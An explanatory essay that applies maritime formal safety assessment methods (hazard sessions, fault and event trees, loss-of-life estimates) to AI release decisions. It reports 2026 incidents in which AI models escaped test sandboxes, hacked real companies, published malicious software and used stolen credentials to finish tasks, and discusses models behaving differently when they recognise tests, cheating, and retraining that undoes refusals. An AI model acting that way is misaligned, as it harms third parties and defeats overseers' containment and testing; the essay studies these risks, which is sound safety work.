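Developers have records of misuse to start from. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) collects case studies of operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas of harm, including cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, and biological misuse. These cases are good for checking whether a hazard list is complete, much like past accidents at the end of a "what if" session. But they include only misuse that Anthropic noticed, and it was probably least likely to notice the most skilful users. The under-reporting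 that IACS describes in shipping has a different cause, but it also leaves the records incomplete.

An AI agent also differs from a ship in that it works towards a goal. Unlike a jammed rudder, a model that breaks into a company's computers to complete a task may be pursuing its goal too persistently rather than failing to do its job. Failure mode analysis would miss this hazard, because no component has failed. HAZOP works better, because analysts can treat "more persistence than intended" as a deviation. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, the method that the IMO's code for autonomous ships refers to, may fit best, because analysts look for actions that are unsafe in a given situation even if every part works.

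### Hazard lists and methods in use for AI

Most AI developers begin with a short list of severe risks rather than an open search. The frontier safety frameworks take this approach, as does the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign the code must also look for others. A fixed list ensures that everyone examines the same well-known dangers, which serves the analytical half of step 1 but does little for the creative half.

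Better methods are available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points to two proposals from 2025 that adapt practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Wisakanto and colleagues propose a systematic method for identifying and analysing risks, and Campos and colleagues propose a complete risk management framework. An international standard, IEC 31010, also helps analysts choose among assessment techniques. However, Ziosi and colleagues find that people have so far made only limited use of established risk management practices for frontier AI, and that most AI-specific standards predate general-purpose models and deal with narrower systems.

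AI assessors can run a model through the same situation as often as they like, whereas shipping assessors can't repeatedly sink a ferry to see what happens. In *red-teaming*, testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, much like a "what if" session in which they try the scenarios on the system itself. But testers only find what they think of testing for, and a model may behave differently in a test than in real use. Tests also caused serious incidents in 2026.

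### The 2026 test incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic responded by searching its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases, among 141,006 test runs, in which a version of Anthropic's model Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations.

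The tests were exercises in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that there was no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that had built the tests, there was:

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name, and attacked that instead. It did so in four separate runs and obtained passwords and several hundred rows from a database.
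- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. To open an account there it needed an email address, and it tried several ways of paying for a phone number to get one before it found an email provider that didn't ask for a number. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. The model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems.
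- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic added a fourth case in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, but the first search missed the batch of records containing the incident. A much wider search of about 481 million records then found no other cases as serious.

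No injuries have been reported, so these events count as near misses by the illustrative study's measure. The severity formula can't score them, because the logarithm of zero equivalent fatalities is undefined. Rev.2's table also has a column for damage to the ship, and an AI study would need something similar for damage to computers and data, or its ranking would leave out the most informative events on record.

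The three cases in the first search involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500, but this is weak evidence of how often a released model would do the same. Four of the six runs were the same exercise with the same flaw, so they are hardly independent. The models were also running without the filters that protect the public versions, and the exercises instructed them to attack something. As at sea, the records are also incomplete. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins themselves.

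### Would a hazard session have foreseen them?

A competent session would probably have found the misconfiguration. The IMO suggests "loss of containment" as one topic for "what if" questions, and any network engineer might ask, "What if the test environment is connected to the internet after all?" Failure mode analysis, which is best at finding single points of failure, would also have pointed to the environment's configuration. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on that one layer of defence.

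It is easy to come up with the right question afterwards, and Anthropic had not been careless about security in general. It had started a company-wide effort in April, moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work, and used its own models to look for weaknesses in its test environments. By its own account, this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. A group that worked methodically through every place where the model ran, and included someone from the partner company, would have had a better chance of finding this gap than a group of experts thinking about security in general.

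A group that found the misconfiguration and wrote down "internet left on by mistake" would have covered only Anthropic's own cases. OpenAI's models got out of a properly sealed environment. In another test, which Anthropic also mentions, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. The group would have done better to write down the hazard, a model with hacking skills and no filters reaching the internet, and then look for all the ways this could happen.

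The models' behaviour was harder to foresee. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had been misinformed. By September it had changed its mind and described two faults in the models, a tendency to explain away evidence that the internet was real and a willingness to do harm to finish a task. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

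Both faults had appeared before in milder forms. For example, an earlier model had recklessly searched for users' credentials, and another had reasoned its way into fixing prices in a business simulation. So the analytical half of a session would have had earlier cases to draw on. It was harder to see that these habits could combine with an open network and an exercise with no valid solution to produce a real attack. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its limits, and it says its testing before release "did not anticipate" the incidents. FRAM is meant to reveal this sort of combination, though nobody has shown that it would have done so here.

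Once a hazard is known, AI developers can investigate it quickly. Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The company is cautious about these rates because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated.

The illustrative study would have missed the incidents for the simpler reason that it defines its system as the model and its tools "as an online product". All of these break-ins happened in tests, outside the product. Participants in a hazard session about the public release would not have considered those tests unless someone had first asked the decision makers to widen the scope.

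## Step 2: estimating the risk

In step 2, analysts estimate how often each remaining scenario would happen and how much harm it would do. For common accidents, they can count past cases. For a disaster that has happened once or never, they break it down into more common events, estimate how likely each one is, and combine the results. For example, few ferries have burned out at sea, but there are many records of lorry fires, sprinkler tests and pump failures.

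### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back to its causes. Suppose the unwanted event is that no water reaches the sprinklers on a ferry's vehicle deck. This happens if someone has left a valve closed, or if the main pump and the backup pump both fail. Analysts join causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough, and with an AND gate if they all have to occur together. With invented probabilities of 0.004 for the closed valve, 0.02 for the main pump and 0.05 for the backup, the calculation is:

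Both pumps fail: 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

No water: 0.001 + 0.004 = 0.005

Adding the two probabilities slightly overstates the result, because it counts twice the rare case in which the valve is closed and both pumps are broken. The exact figure is 1 − (1 − 0.001) × (1 − 0.004) = 0.004996. The valve accounts for about four-fifths of the failures, so adding a third pump would reduce the risk only a little.

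An event tree works forwards from a first event to its possible outcomes. At each branch, a safeguard either works or fails. Suppose a ferry has 0.02 serious vehicle-deck fires per ship-year. In each fire, the probability that the sprinklers get no water is 0.005, and if that happens, the probability that the crew fails to contain the fire with hoses is 0.3. An uncontrolled fire would then happen 0.02 × 0.005 × 0.3 = 0.00003 times per ship-year, or once in about 33,000 ship-years. A ferry company could not measure such a low rate directly, but it could find evidence for each of the three inputs.

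In the ferry example, the fault tree supplies the 0.005 for one branch of the event tree. The FSA guidelines call the combination of all the fault and event trees for a ship a *risk contribution tree*. It covers every category of accident within the study's scope, such as collision, grounding and fire, and adds up their outcomes. Analysts can then see which categories and causes contribute most to the total risk.

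Some branches depend on what people do rather than on whether equipment works. *Human reliability analysis* is a set of techniques for estimating how often people make mistakes in a given task. Analysts list the tasks, pick out those where an error matters, and estimate a probability for each error, ideally by dividing the number of errors by the number of opportunities to make them. Germany and IACS wanted the first, rough pass to cover interactions between people and machines as well as among people.

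If nobody has counted the errors, analysts can use a technique such as HEART (human error assessment and reduction technique). They start with a standard error rate for the type of task and multiply it by a factor for each condition that makes mistakes more likely. Suppose the standard rate for setting a valve by written procedure is 0.003, and extreme time pressure multiplies it by 11. An analyst who thinks the crew faces 40% of that pressure would use a multiplier of (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5, which gives an error probability of 0.015. Using this figure for the closed valve would raise the sprinklers' failure probability from 0.005 to 0.016. The 40% is the analyst's opinion, yet it affects the result more than both pumps together.

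### Potential loss of life and the F-N curve

To get one number for the harm to people, analysts multiply each scenario's frequency, F, by its equivalent fatalities, S, and add up the results. This is the *potential loss of life* (PLL), the expected number of deaths per year:

PLL = Σ (F × S)

PLL does not show whether people die one at a time or all at once. For that, analysts draw an *F-N curve*, a graph of how often accidents killing N or more people are expected. Suppose a class of ferries has had five fatal accidents in 10,000 ship-years, which killed 1, 1, 2, 5 and 40 people. Analysts begin with the deadliest accident and count downwards:

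| N | Accidents with N or more deaths | Frequency per ship-year |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.0005 |

Analysts plot the frequency of accidents with N or more deaths against N, with logarithmic scales on both axes, and get a line that steps down to the right. Decision makers later compare this line with others that mark tolerable and intolerable risk.

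The five accidents killed 49 people, so the PLL is 49 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0049 deaths per ship-year. Adding up the F-N curve's frequencies for N = 1, N = 2 and so on up to N = 40 gives the same figure. But different curves can give the same PLL. If 49 accidents had each killed one person over the same 10,000 ship-years, the PLL would still be 0.0049, but the curve would end at N = 1.

Forty of the 49 deaths came from a single accident. If it had happened a year after the records ended, the PLL would have been 0.0009, less than a fifth as high. The right-hand end of an F-N curve is often based on a few events like this. For accidents worse than any on record, analysts have to estimate the points with a model.

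### A real model: cargo fires on container ships

*CARGOSAFE Report* (Wilkens, Ruge and colleagues, 2023), commissioned by the European Maritime Safety Agency, models fires that start in the cargo of container ships. According to IACS's *Technical evaluation of the CARGOSAFE FSA study* (2024), the study follows the structure of Rev.2.

In three accident databases, the team found 124 such fires between 1997 and 2021. The fleet had 101,758 ship-years of service in that time, so the frequency was 124 ÷ 101,758 = 0.0012 fires per ship-year, or one fire in about 820 ship-years. The frequency per ship roughly doubled over the period, but ships also grew, and the frequency per unit of container capacity stayed about the same. Wilkens and colleagues concluded that the average container was as likely to catch fire as before, and that bigger ships have more fires because they carry more containers.

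They therefore made each ship's fire frequency proportional to its capacity. The median ship, with room for 2,600 standard containers, has an estimated 0.00096 fires per ship-year. For the largest ships, the rule predicts 0.0056 fires per ship-year, but the recorded frequency is 0.0033. The recorded figure comes from only 11 fires, so it is hard to tell whether the rule is wrong.

The model is a "bow tie", with fault trees for the causes of a fire on the left, the fire in the middle, and event trees for what follows on the right. Fires on deck and in the hold have separate event trees because crews fight them differently. On deck, the crew can fight a burning container with hoses, and they stop about half of the slow fires at the first container. If there is smoke in the hold, the master rarely sends anyone in, and the usual response is to release carbon dioxide.

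The main branches for a hold fire have the following probabilities. Multiplying each column by the median ship's 0.000564 hold fires per ship-year gives the last row.

| | Slow fire, e.g. charcoal | Fast fire, e.g. lithium-ion batteries | Explosion, e.g. calcium hypochlorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hold fires | 42.6% | 35.3% | 22.1% |
| Crew fails to stop it at the first container | 99% | 99% | 100% |
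| Carbon dioxide fails or has no recorded effect | 58.6% | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| Fire escapes from the hold | 5.6% | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| Escaping fires per ship-year | 0.000008 | 0.000041 | 0.000030 |

Together, a fire escapes from the hold about 0.00008 times per ship-year, or once in some 12,600 ship-years.

A further set of trees covers outside help, damage and evacuation, and leads to 44 outcomes, each with an assumed number of deaths and injuries. For example, a fast fire that escapes from the hold is assumed to cause either one or three deaths plus five injuries, and an explosion that escapes from the hold is assumed to cause three deaths. Each injury counts as 0.1 equivalent fatalities. On the median ship, fires that escape from the hold make up only 8% of cargo fires but between two-fifths and two-thirds of the expected equivalent fatalities from them. The PLL for all cargo fires on this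 ship is 0.00039 equivalent fatalities per ship-year.

For fires that have already happened, an event tree adds little to a simple count. The records include about five fast fires that escaped from the hold, and counting them gives nearly the same frequency as multiplying the four branches together. But with the tree, analysts can also change one branch, such as the failure rate of the carbon dioxide system, and see how the total changes. They will need to do this in step 3 for measures that no ship has yet adopted.

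### How good the maritime data are

The recorded deaths give a PLL of 0.00015, so the model's figure is 2.7 times as high. Wilkens and colleagues consider this a good match because the two are of the same order of magnitude, and they suggest that the model includes deaths that nobody observed or reported. The match is somewhat worse per fire, with 0.41 equivalent fatalities in the model and 0.12 in the records, a ratio of 3.4. The PLL ratio is lower because the historical figure is for the whole fleet, whose average ship is larger than the median ship and so has more fires.

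For Rev.3, Germany and IACS proposed that analysts check a model's output against other information and expect a typical model to give a higher risk than the historical data do, because accidents are under-reported. This is a reasonable check against models that are too optimistic. But it sets no upper limit, so an analyst whose model gives ten times the recorded risk could also attribute the difference to under-reporting. In this case, the extra risk could just as well come from pessimistic assumptions, since experts set the number of deaths for each outcome, and Wilkens and colleagues counted as a failure every case in which the effect of carbon dioxide was unknown.

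They also argued that under-reporting was negligible. About 85% of the ships were classed by IACS members, and these ships had about 88% of the recorded accidents. If other ships reported far fewer of their accidents, the gap between the percentages should be wider. However, the comparison shows only that both groups report about equally well, and the percentages would be the same if both left out half of their fires. The study's expert group pointed out that the databases contain only fairly severe fires, and that insurers may know of many more.

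The missing small fires have little effect on the PLL, because including them would raise the number of fires but lower the share that turn deadly, and the two changes would roughly cancel out. They matter more for judging how much a better fire detector would help, because a fire that burns out or that the crew quickly puts out is evidence of how well early action works.

Even when a fire is in the database, its record often lacks details that the model needs. In 48% of the cases, the records do not show whether dangerous goods started the fire. Dangerous goods caused 81% of the fires if the unknown cases resemble the known ones, but 42% if they caused none of the unknown cases. The records are also incomplete on whether shippers declared the dangerous goods properly, so the share misdeclared or undeclared could be anywhere from 27% to 63%. Wilkens and colleagues used the high figure both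 times, which makes improperly declared dangerous goods the cause of 0.81 × 0.63 = 51% of fires. The low figures would give 0.42 × 0.27 = 11%. A rule against false declarations would therefore look four to five times as useful with the high figures as with the low ones, although both estimates use the same 124 fires.

Old data are another difficulty. Container ships built since the start of 2016 must carry a lance that can pierce a container and spray water mist inside, and those that stack containers five or more high on deck must also carry mobile water cannons. Most of the period from 1997 to 2021 was before 2016, so the records mainly describe crews without this equipment. The experts also expected fires from lithium-ion batteries to increase. These changes push the risk in opposite directions, and an average over 25 years doesn't show either of them.

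Data on human error are even scarcer. The study's hazard workshops assumed a full and trained crew, nobody impaired when the fire starts, and containers stacked and lashed according to procedure. Such assumptions keep a study manageable, but they exclude many of the mistakes that human reliability analysis is supposed to find. They also conflict with Wang's advice that the base case should reflect what people actually do. The lower levels of the fault trees, which include errors such as poor packaging, have no numbers. Experts judged only which causes were relevant to which goods.

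Wilkens and colleagues used expert judgement where the records were insufficient, and marked where they did so. One example is the 99% in the table above, because the database contains no case of a crew stopping a hold fire at the first container. Another is the 5.6% for slow fires that escape from the hold. When every recorded case had the same outcome, the team added one imaginary case with the opposite outcome, so that the model would not give that outcome a probability of zero. The records include 17 slow fires that carbon dioxide did not stop, none of which escaped, so adding one imaginary escape gives 1 in 18, or 5.6%. This is better than entering zero, but a reader who sees only "5.6%" could not tell that the records contain no such escape.

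The guidelines describe two ways to deal with such weak spots, but only in the appendices. *Sensitivity analysis* shows which inputs most influence the result, and *uncertainty analysis* shows how far off the result could be. Germany and IACS wanted both defined in the main text. Without such an analysis, a PLL calculated from a few opinions looks as reliable as one calculated from thousands of accidents.

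### The illustrative release decision in numbers

Scenario D, the attack on essential services, has never happened with the help of an AI model, so the analysts need an event tree. All the numbers are invented, like the rest of the example:

| Branch | Estimate | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts by people using the model | 20 per model-year | Police and security companies' records |
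| The model's help is decisive | 0.05 | Trials comparing attackers with and without the model |
| The target's defences fail | 0.01 | Authorised break-in tests at utilities |
| The failure spreads widely | 0.1 | Past blackouts and software outages |

20 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 per model-year

People have at least some experience of each event in the table. For the spread of failures, analysts could look at the 2024 computer crashes caused by a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) mentions the incident as a reminder that the way a company distributes updates can create risk.

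Scenario D would cause 10,000 equivalent fatalities, so it contributes 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 to the PLL. Scenario A, the criminal attack with limited harm, contributes 1, so the PLL for both is 11 equivalent fatalities per model-year. Scenarios B and C would add to this, but the example omits them to keep the arithmetic short.

If we count equivalent fatalities as deaths, the F-N curve has a frequency of 1.001 at N = 1, then drops to 0.001 and stays there until N = 10,000. It is flat over that range because the analysts included no outcomes between one death and 10,000. This is hardly realistic, since an attack on a power grid could also fail halfway and kill 50 people. A real study would therefore need B and C.

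Suppose each of the three probabilities could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction. If all three are too high, the true frequency is 0.001 ÷ 27, or about 0.00004 per model-year. If all three are too low, it is 0.001 × 27 = 0.027. D's contribution to the PLL could therefore be anywhere from 0.4 to 270 deaths per model-year. A is the bigger problem at the low end of that range, but at the high end D is so much worse that A hardly matters.

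If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, because all three are unlikely to go in the same direction. The combined factor is then about 3 to the power of √3, or 6.7, and the range narrows to between 0.00015 and 0.0067. But if the same experts supplied all three numbers, a general tendency to underrate attackers would affect every branch, so the wider range is safer to report.

Using the central estimate of 0.001 can also understate the risk. PLL is an expected value, so the analysts should average over the possible frequencies, and high ones pull the average up. If 0.00004, 0.001 and 0.027 were equally likely, the average would be 0.0093, and D would contribute 93 deaths per model-year instead of 10. Uncertainty about a rare catastrophe is therefore a reason to raise the PLL, as long as the high frequencies are plausible.

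### When the branches are not independent

Multiplying along an event tree gives the right answer only if each probability is conditional on the earlier branches. The 0.1 for the spread of the failure must therefore be the probability of spread after an attack has got through one target's defences. Analysts who estimate it from outages in general are assuming that the spread is independent of the breach.

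They may well have a common cause. Suppose that 10% of the time, many utilities run software with the same undiscovered flaw:

| | Flaw present (10% of the time) | No flaw (90% of the time) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences fail | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Failure spreads | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The averages are the same as before, but in this example the defences fail only when the flaw is present, and the failure then spreads with a probability of 0.55. The frequency of D becomes 20 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.55 = 0.0055 per model-year, and its contribution to the PLL rises from 10 to 55. The original estimate was too low by a factor of 5.5, even though every number used in it was correct as an average.

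A *Bayesian network* can include such connections. Analysts draw each uncertain fact as a point, add arrows from causes to effects, and give each point a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. Here, one arrow would run from the shared flaw to the failure of the defences and another from the flaw to the spread. Analysts can also use the network to reason from effects back to causes. If attackers break into one utility, the probability that the flaw exists rises from 10% to 100%, which raises the estimated risk for every other utility. However, someone has to fill in all the tables, and information about connections is usually scarcer than information about the separate events.

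An AI model can be a common cause of failure. If thousands of companies use the same model to write or check their software, one blind spot could leave the same flaw in all of it. The model's help and the failure of the defences may also be connected, because a model good enough to provide decisive help is likely to find weaknesses that human testers have missed. Break-in tests by humans would then give too low a figure for the third branch.

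### What counts as evidence about an AI model

Shipping had more than 100,000 ship-years of records on container ships alone. Frontier AI has far fewer model-years, and the models keep changing. If no event of a certain kind occurs in n years of observation, we can be 95% confident that its true frequency is below 3 ÷ n. A hundred model-years without scenario D would show only that its frequency is below 0.03 per model-year, which does not even rule out the top of the range above. Showing that it is below 0.001 would take 3,000 model-years without scenario D, from comparable models.

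Test results are much easier to get, and developers have a lot of them, but a test score doesn't measure how often harm occurs. Suppose testers give two models the same tasks, and model X cheats in 2% of runs and model Y in 60% (these numbers are invented).

The cheating rate is useful for comparing models. For a PLL, analysts would also need to know how many tasks people give each model, how many of those resemble the test scenarios, how often a cheat goes unnoticed, and how much damage it then does. If users give X a billion comparable tasks a year and Y ten million, then at the tested rates X would cheat 20 million times and Y 6 million times, although Y is 30 times as likely to cheat on any one task. Most of these cheats would probably harm no one, and the cheating rate doesn't show which ones would.

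AI analysts may also learn little about a new model from results for the previous one. Shipping analysts worry about the same problem after a change in design, but with records that are 25 years old.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and never cheats in those. If it cheats in 1% of all test runs, it must be cheating in 10% of the runs it mistakes for real use. An analyst who entered 1% in an event tree would understate the risk tenfold. Tests can also overstate the risk, as may have happened with the newer Claude models that acted harmfully only in what they had recognised as a simulation. Fire drills have a similar weakness, since a crew that knows it is in a drill may be calmer or lazier than in a real fire, but analysts know which way most crews differ.

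Bloomfield and Rushby, specialists in critical systems such as flight control, have a more basic objection to treating test results as evidence of safety. They stress that safety is a property of a system in its environment, because that is where the hazards are. The US aviation regulator, for example, certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software on its own. The makers of a general-purpose model don't know all the products that others will build with it, so they can hardly analyse the hazards of each. Bloomfield and Rushby also regard red-teaming as a weak form of assurance.

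The illustrative study avoids part of this problem by assessing one online product with known tools. It doesn't avoid the rest, because the last two branches of scenario D depend on the state of other people's power grids, which no test of the model can measure.

### The dispute over putting numbers on AI risk

Some researchers have started to build the missing models anyway. Wisakanto and colleagues' 2025 proposal adapts *probabilistic risk assessment*, the nuclear industry's version of the tree methods described above. Assessors go through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They then assign bands of likelihood and severity, record the evidence and assumptions behind them, and compile the results in a risk report card. Bands are sensible where the evidence doesn't support an exact number. The proposal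 offers a procedure and a tool, but estimates made with them can still be wrong, however well documented.

The research organisation SaferAI has gone further and produced estimates. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett, Murray and colleagues built nine models of different cyberattacks. They divided each attack into steps from a public catalogue of hackers' techniques, then estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. To connect these estimates with test results, they asked experts to estimate each quantity for an AI with a given score on two hacking benchmarks. The experts took part in a Delphi study, in which participants can revise their answers after seeing those of others. Language models also gave estimates in the role of experts. A computer simulation then combined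 the estimates many times, drawing different values from their ranges each time.

The results showed that AI made attacks faster and more effective and let them reach more targets, though the effects differed between attacks. This is the most direct attempt so far to get from a test score to a frequency of harm. But the link between the two is still expert opinion, and the simulated experts may only repeat what people have written on the subject. Simulation is good at carrying uncertainty through a long calculation, but it cannot reveal an error that all the experts share.

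Critics doubt that such numbers should guide decisions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecast needs support from similar past events, a tested theory, or the forecaster's record on comparable questions. They find none of these for the risk that AI will wipe out humanity. That risk is much further from experience than a cyberattack on a power grid. Their argument has little force for scenario A, because criminals attack hospitals every year. It applies fairly well to D as a whole, and breaking D into branches helps to answer it only to the extent that there is evidence for each branch.

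The tree itself may also be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to build software to its safety requirements. The accidents came from flaws in the requirements and in the analysis of hazards and surroundings behind them. In the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. Uncertainty ranges don't account for a missing branch like this, because they cover only the branches that someone drew. Goerlandt raises a similar concern about fault trees for autonomous ships.

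The critical-systems engineers have an alternative that doesn't require estimating how often the worst events happen. In the nuclear industry, designers agree on a *design basis*, the most severe conditions that a plant must withstand, then show that the plant can withstand them. Bloomfield and Rushby think that the commitments AI companies made in Seoul resemble this worst-case approach, but complain that nobody explained how the worst cases were chosen. Without frequencies, it is also hard to tell whether money is better spent guarding against one worst case or another.

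Ziosi and colleagues attribute the lack of a stable scientific consensus in this field to the speed of technical change, so the dispute is unlikely to end soon. A developer has to make release decisions in the meantime, and the risk remains even if the developer doesn't estimate the frequency of D. The estimate is most useful for comparing options. A filter that halves the share of attempts in which the model's help is decisive also halves D's frequency, whether the true value is 0.00004 or 0.027. But it would prevent about 0.2 deaths per model-year at the lower value and 135 at the higher. The developer can therefore be fairly confident about which of two filters on the same branch works better, but much less confident about how many deaths either would prevent.

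## Step 3: devising measures to reduce the risk

In step 3, the group turns the risk estimates from step 2 into a short list of options for decision makers.

### From a risk estimate to a list of options

In Rev.2, the IMO divides this work into four stages. In the first, the group chooses the parts of the risk model that most need control. It looks for high overall risk, frequent events even if they do little damage, very severe events even if they are rare, and places where the analysts have little confidence in their numbers. In the illustrative AI release, scenario D, the attack on essential services, meets three of these criteria. It accounts for 10 of the 11 expected deaths per model-year, it is by far the most severe scenario, and its true contribution could be anywhere from 0.4 to 270. Scenario A, the criminal attack with limited harm, meets the frequency criterion because it happens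 about once per model-year.

Next, the group lists possible *risk control measures*, each of which controls one part of the risk. For Rev.3, Germany and IACS proposed that the experts in the hazard sessions draw up a first list while they are still together. They also wanted to let groups consider technology still in development. That would suit AI, where safeguards change quickly, but it would also let a developer count the risk reduction from a filter that doesn't work yet. The analysts should at least estimate the chance that such a measure will be ready in time.

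In step 3, the analysts rerun the model from step 2 with each measure in place. In the container ship model by Wilkens and colleagues, fast fires escape from the hold of the median ship 0.000041 times per ship-year, and fires of all kinds escape about 0.00008 times. If a better carbon dioxide system failed half as often against fast fires, the rate for fast fires would fall to about 0.00002 and the total to 0.00006, so about a quarter fewer fires would escape.

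Finally, the group combines measures into risk control options. A smoke detector is little use if nobody responds to the alarm, so one option might consist of a detector, a patrol and a regular drill. Some options prevent accidents, and can prevent several kinds at once, while others stop accidents from getting worse. The group also lists the people and organisations that each option would affect.

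### Where a measure acts and what it needs to work

The group can follow the *causal chain* from cause to consequence and look for a way to intervene at each link. On a ferry, the chain might begin when a worn cable sets a lorry alight. The lorries stand close together and the crew notices late, so the fire spreads across the deck, and passengers die during the evacuation. Better cables, earlier detection, stronger sprinklers and faster evacuation each break the chain at a different link.

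The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) commissioned two studies of ferry fires that together cover most of this chain. The first, FIRESAFE, began in 2016 and dealt with electrical faults and failures to extinguish the fire. FIRESAFE II followed in 2017 and dealt with detection, the crew's decisions, containment and evacuation, and included full-scale tests of detection and extinguishing systems. FIRESAFE found that robust connection boxes, where lorries plug in to the ship's electricity, did the most to reduce the risk from electrical fires. But it called a quick response to fire the most important precaution overall, which is a reason to look for measures along the whole chain and not only at the first link.

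Rev.2 also has a list of attributes that describe how a measure works. Four distinctions matter most:

- A *preventive* measure makes an event less likely, while a *mitigating* one makes its outcome less severe.
- An *inherent* measure is a basic design choice that limits the risk from the start, such as carrying less fuel. A *procedural* one relies on people following instructions. Between the two are engineered safety features, such as sprinklers.
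- A *passive* measure works without anyone or anything having to act. A steel wall holds back a fire whether or not the crew is awake. An *active* measure, such as a pump, has to start at the right moment.
- An *independent* measure has no influence on other parts of the risk model. A *dependent* one does, so its effect on the total is harder to calculate.

Inherent and passive measures are usually more reliable because fewer things have to go right in an emergency. In the sprinkler example from step 2, a valve that someone had left closed caused about four-fifths of the failures.

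### Sorting the safeguards for AI

AI developers have at least seven kinds of safeguard against misuse. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, or train the model to refuse harmful requests. *Misuse filters* are separate programs that check requests and answers and block the harmful ones. With *verified-user access*, the developer offers risky functions only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. *Weight security* protects the model's parameters (weights) from theft. In a *staged release*, a small group gets the model first. The developer can also delay training or release.

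| Safeguard | Preventive or mitigating | Inherent, engineered or procedural | Passive or active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out dangerous training data | Preventive | Inherent | Passive |
| Refusal training | Preventive | Engineered | Active: the model has to recognise the request |
| Misuse filters | Preventive | Engineered | Active |
| Verified-user access | Preventive | Mostly procedural | Active |
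| Weight security | Preventive | Engineered and procedural | Both |
| Staged release | Both: problems appear while few people have access | Procedural | Active |
| Delay | Preventive | Procedural | Passive, while it lasts |

Almost every measure in the table is preventive. The developer can do little to make an attack less harmful once it has happened, because the damage occurs in hospitals and power grids that belong to others. Backups and manual controls would mitigate the damage, but the hospitals and utilities have to install them.

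None of the seven measures is fully independent. Misuse filters, identity checks and staged release work only while the model runs on the developer's computers. A thief who copies the weights gets around all three and can retrain the model to stop refusing. Weight security therefore belongs in every option for the illustrative release, even though it doesn't stop any requests from ordinary users.

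### How well the safeguards work

By these attributes, leaving out dangerous data looks best, and it has also done well in experiments. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some without text on dual-use biology, which could help with medicine or weapons. A keyword search flagged documents with at least two suspicious terms, about 8% of the main training set. In the strictest version, the researchers removed all the flagged documents. In a milder version, used for the last phase of training, they ran the flagged documents through a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

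The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then attacked the models by retraining them on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text related to biological threats. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps. Earlier methods add protections after the main training, and attackers can consistently undo those within several hundred steps or fewer.

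But a model can still use information it has not learned if a user or a search tool supplies it. Adding *circuit-breaking*, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped against this. No combination that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the missing information. Their models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters, so the result needed confirmation on larger models.

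Later work is encouraging on that point. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single tokens instead of whole documents, because harmful passages often occur in otherwise useful texts. *DETER* (2026) reports that they found the method worked better as models grew and tolerated some labelling errors if the developer trained the model for long enough. *DETER* also considers whether developers can use the excluded text to make a model harder to retrain on it.

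The same approach probably would not work for hacking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems more effective against broad fields of knowledge than against narrower behaviours, and large datasets are difficult to filter without errors or a loss of quality. A model needs much of the same knowledge to repair software as to attack it, so removing that knowledge could ruin the product. In the illustrative case, the developer has also already trained the model, so it is too late to filter the training data. Rathi and Radford stress that removing an ability once a model has it is extremely hard. A developer has to plan inherent safeguards when it decides to train a model, and an FSA that starts just before release can consider only weaker kinds of safeguard.

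O'Brien and colleagues measured how little retraining it takes to undo refusal training. This weakness matters little when users can reach the model only through the developer's website, but a great deal once someone has the weights.

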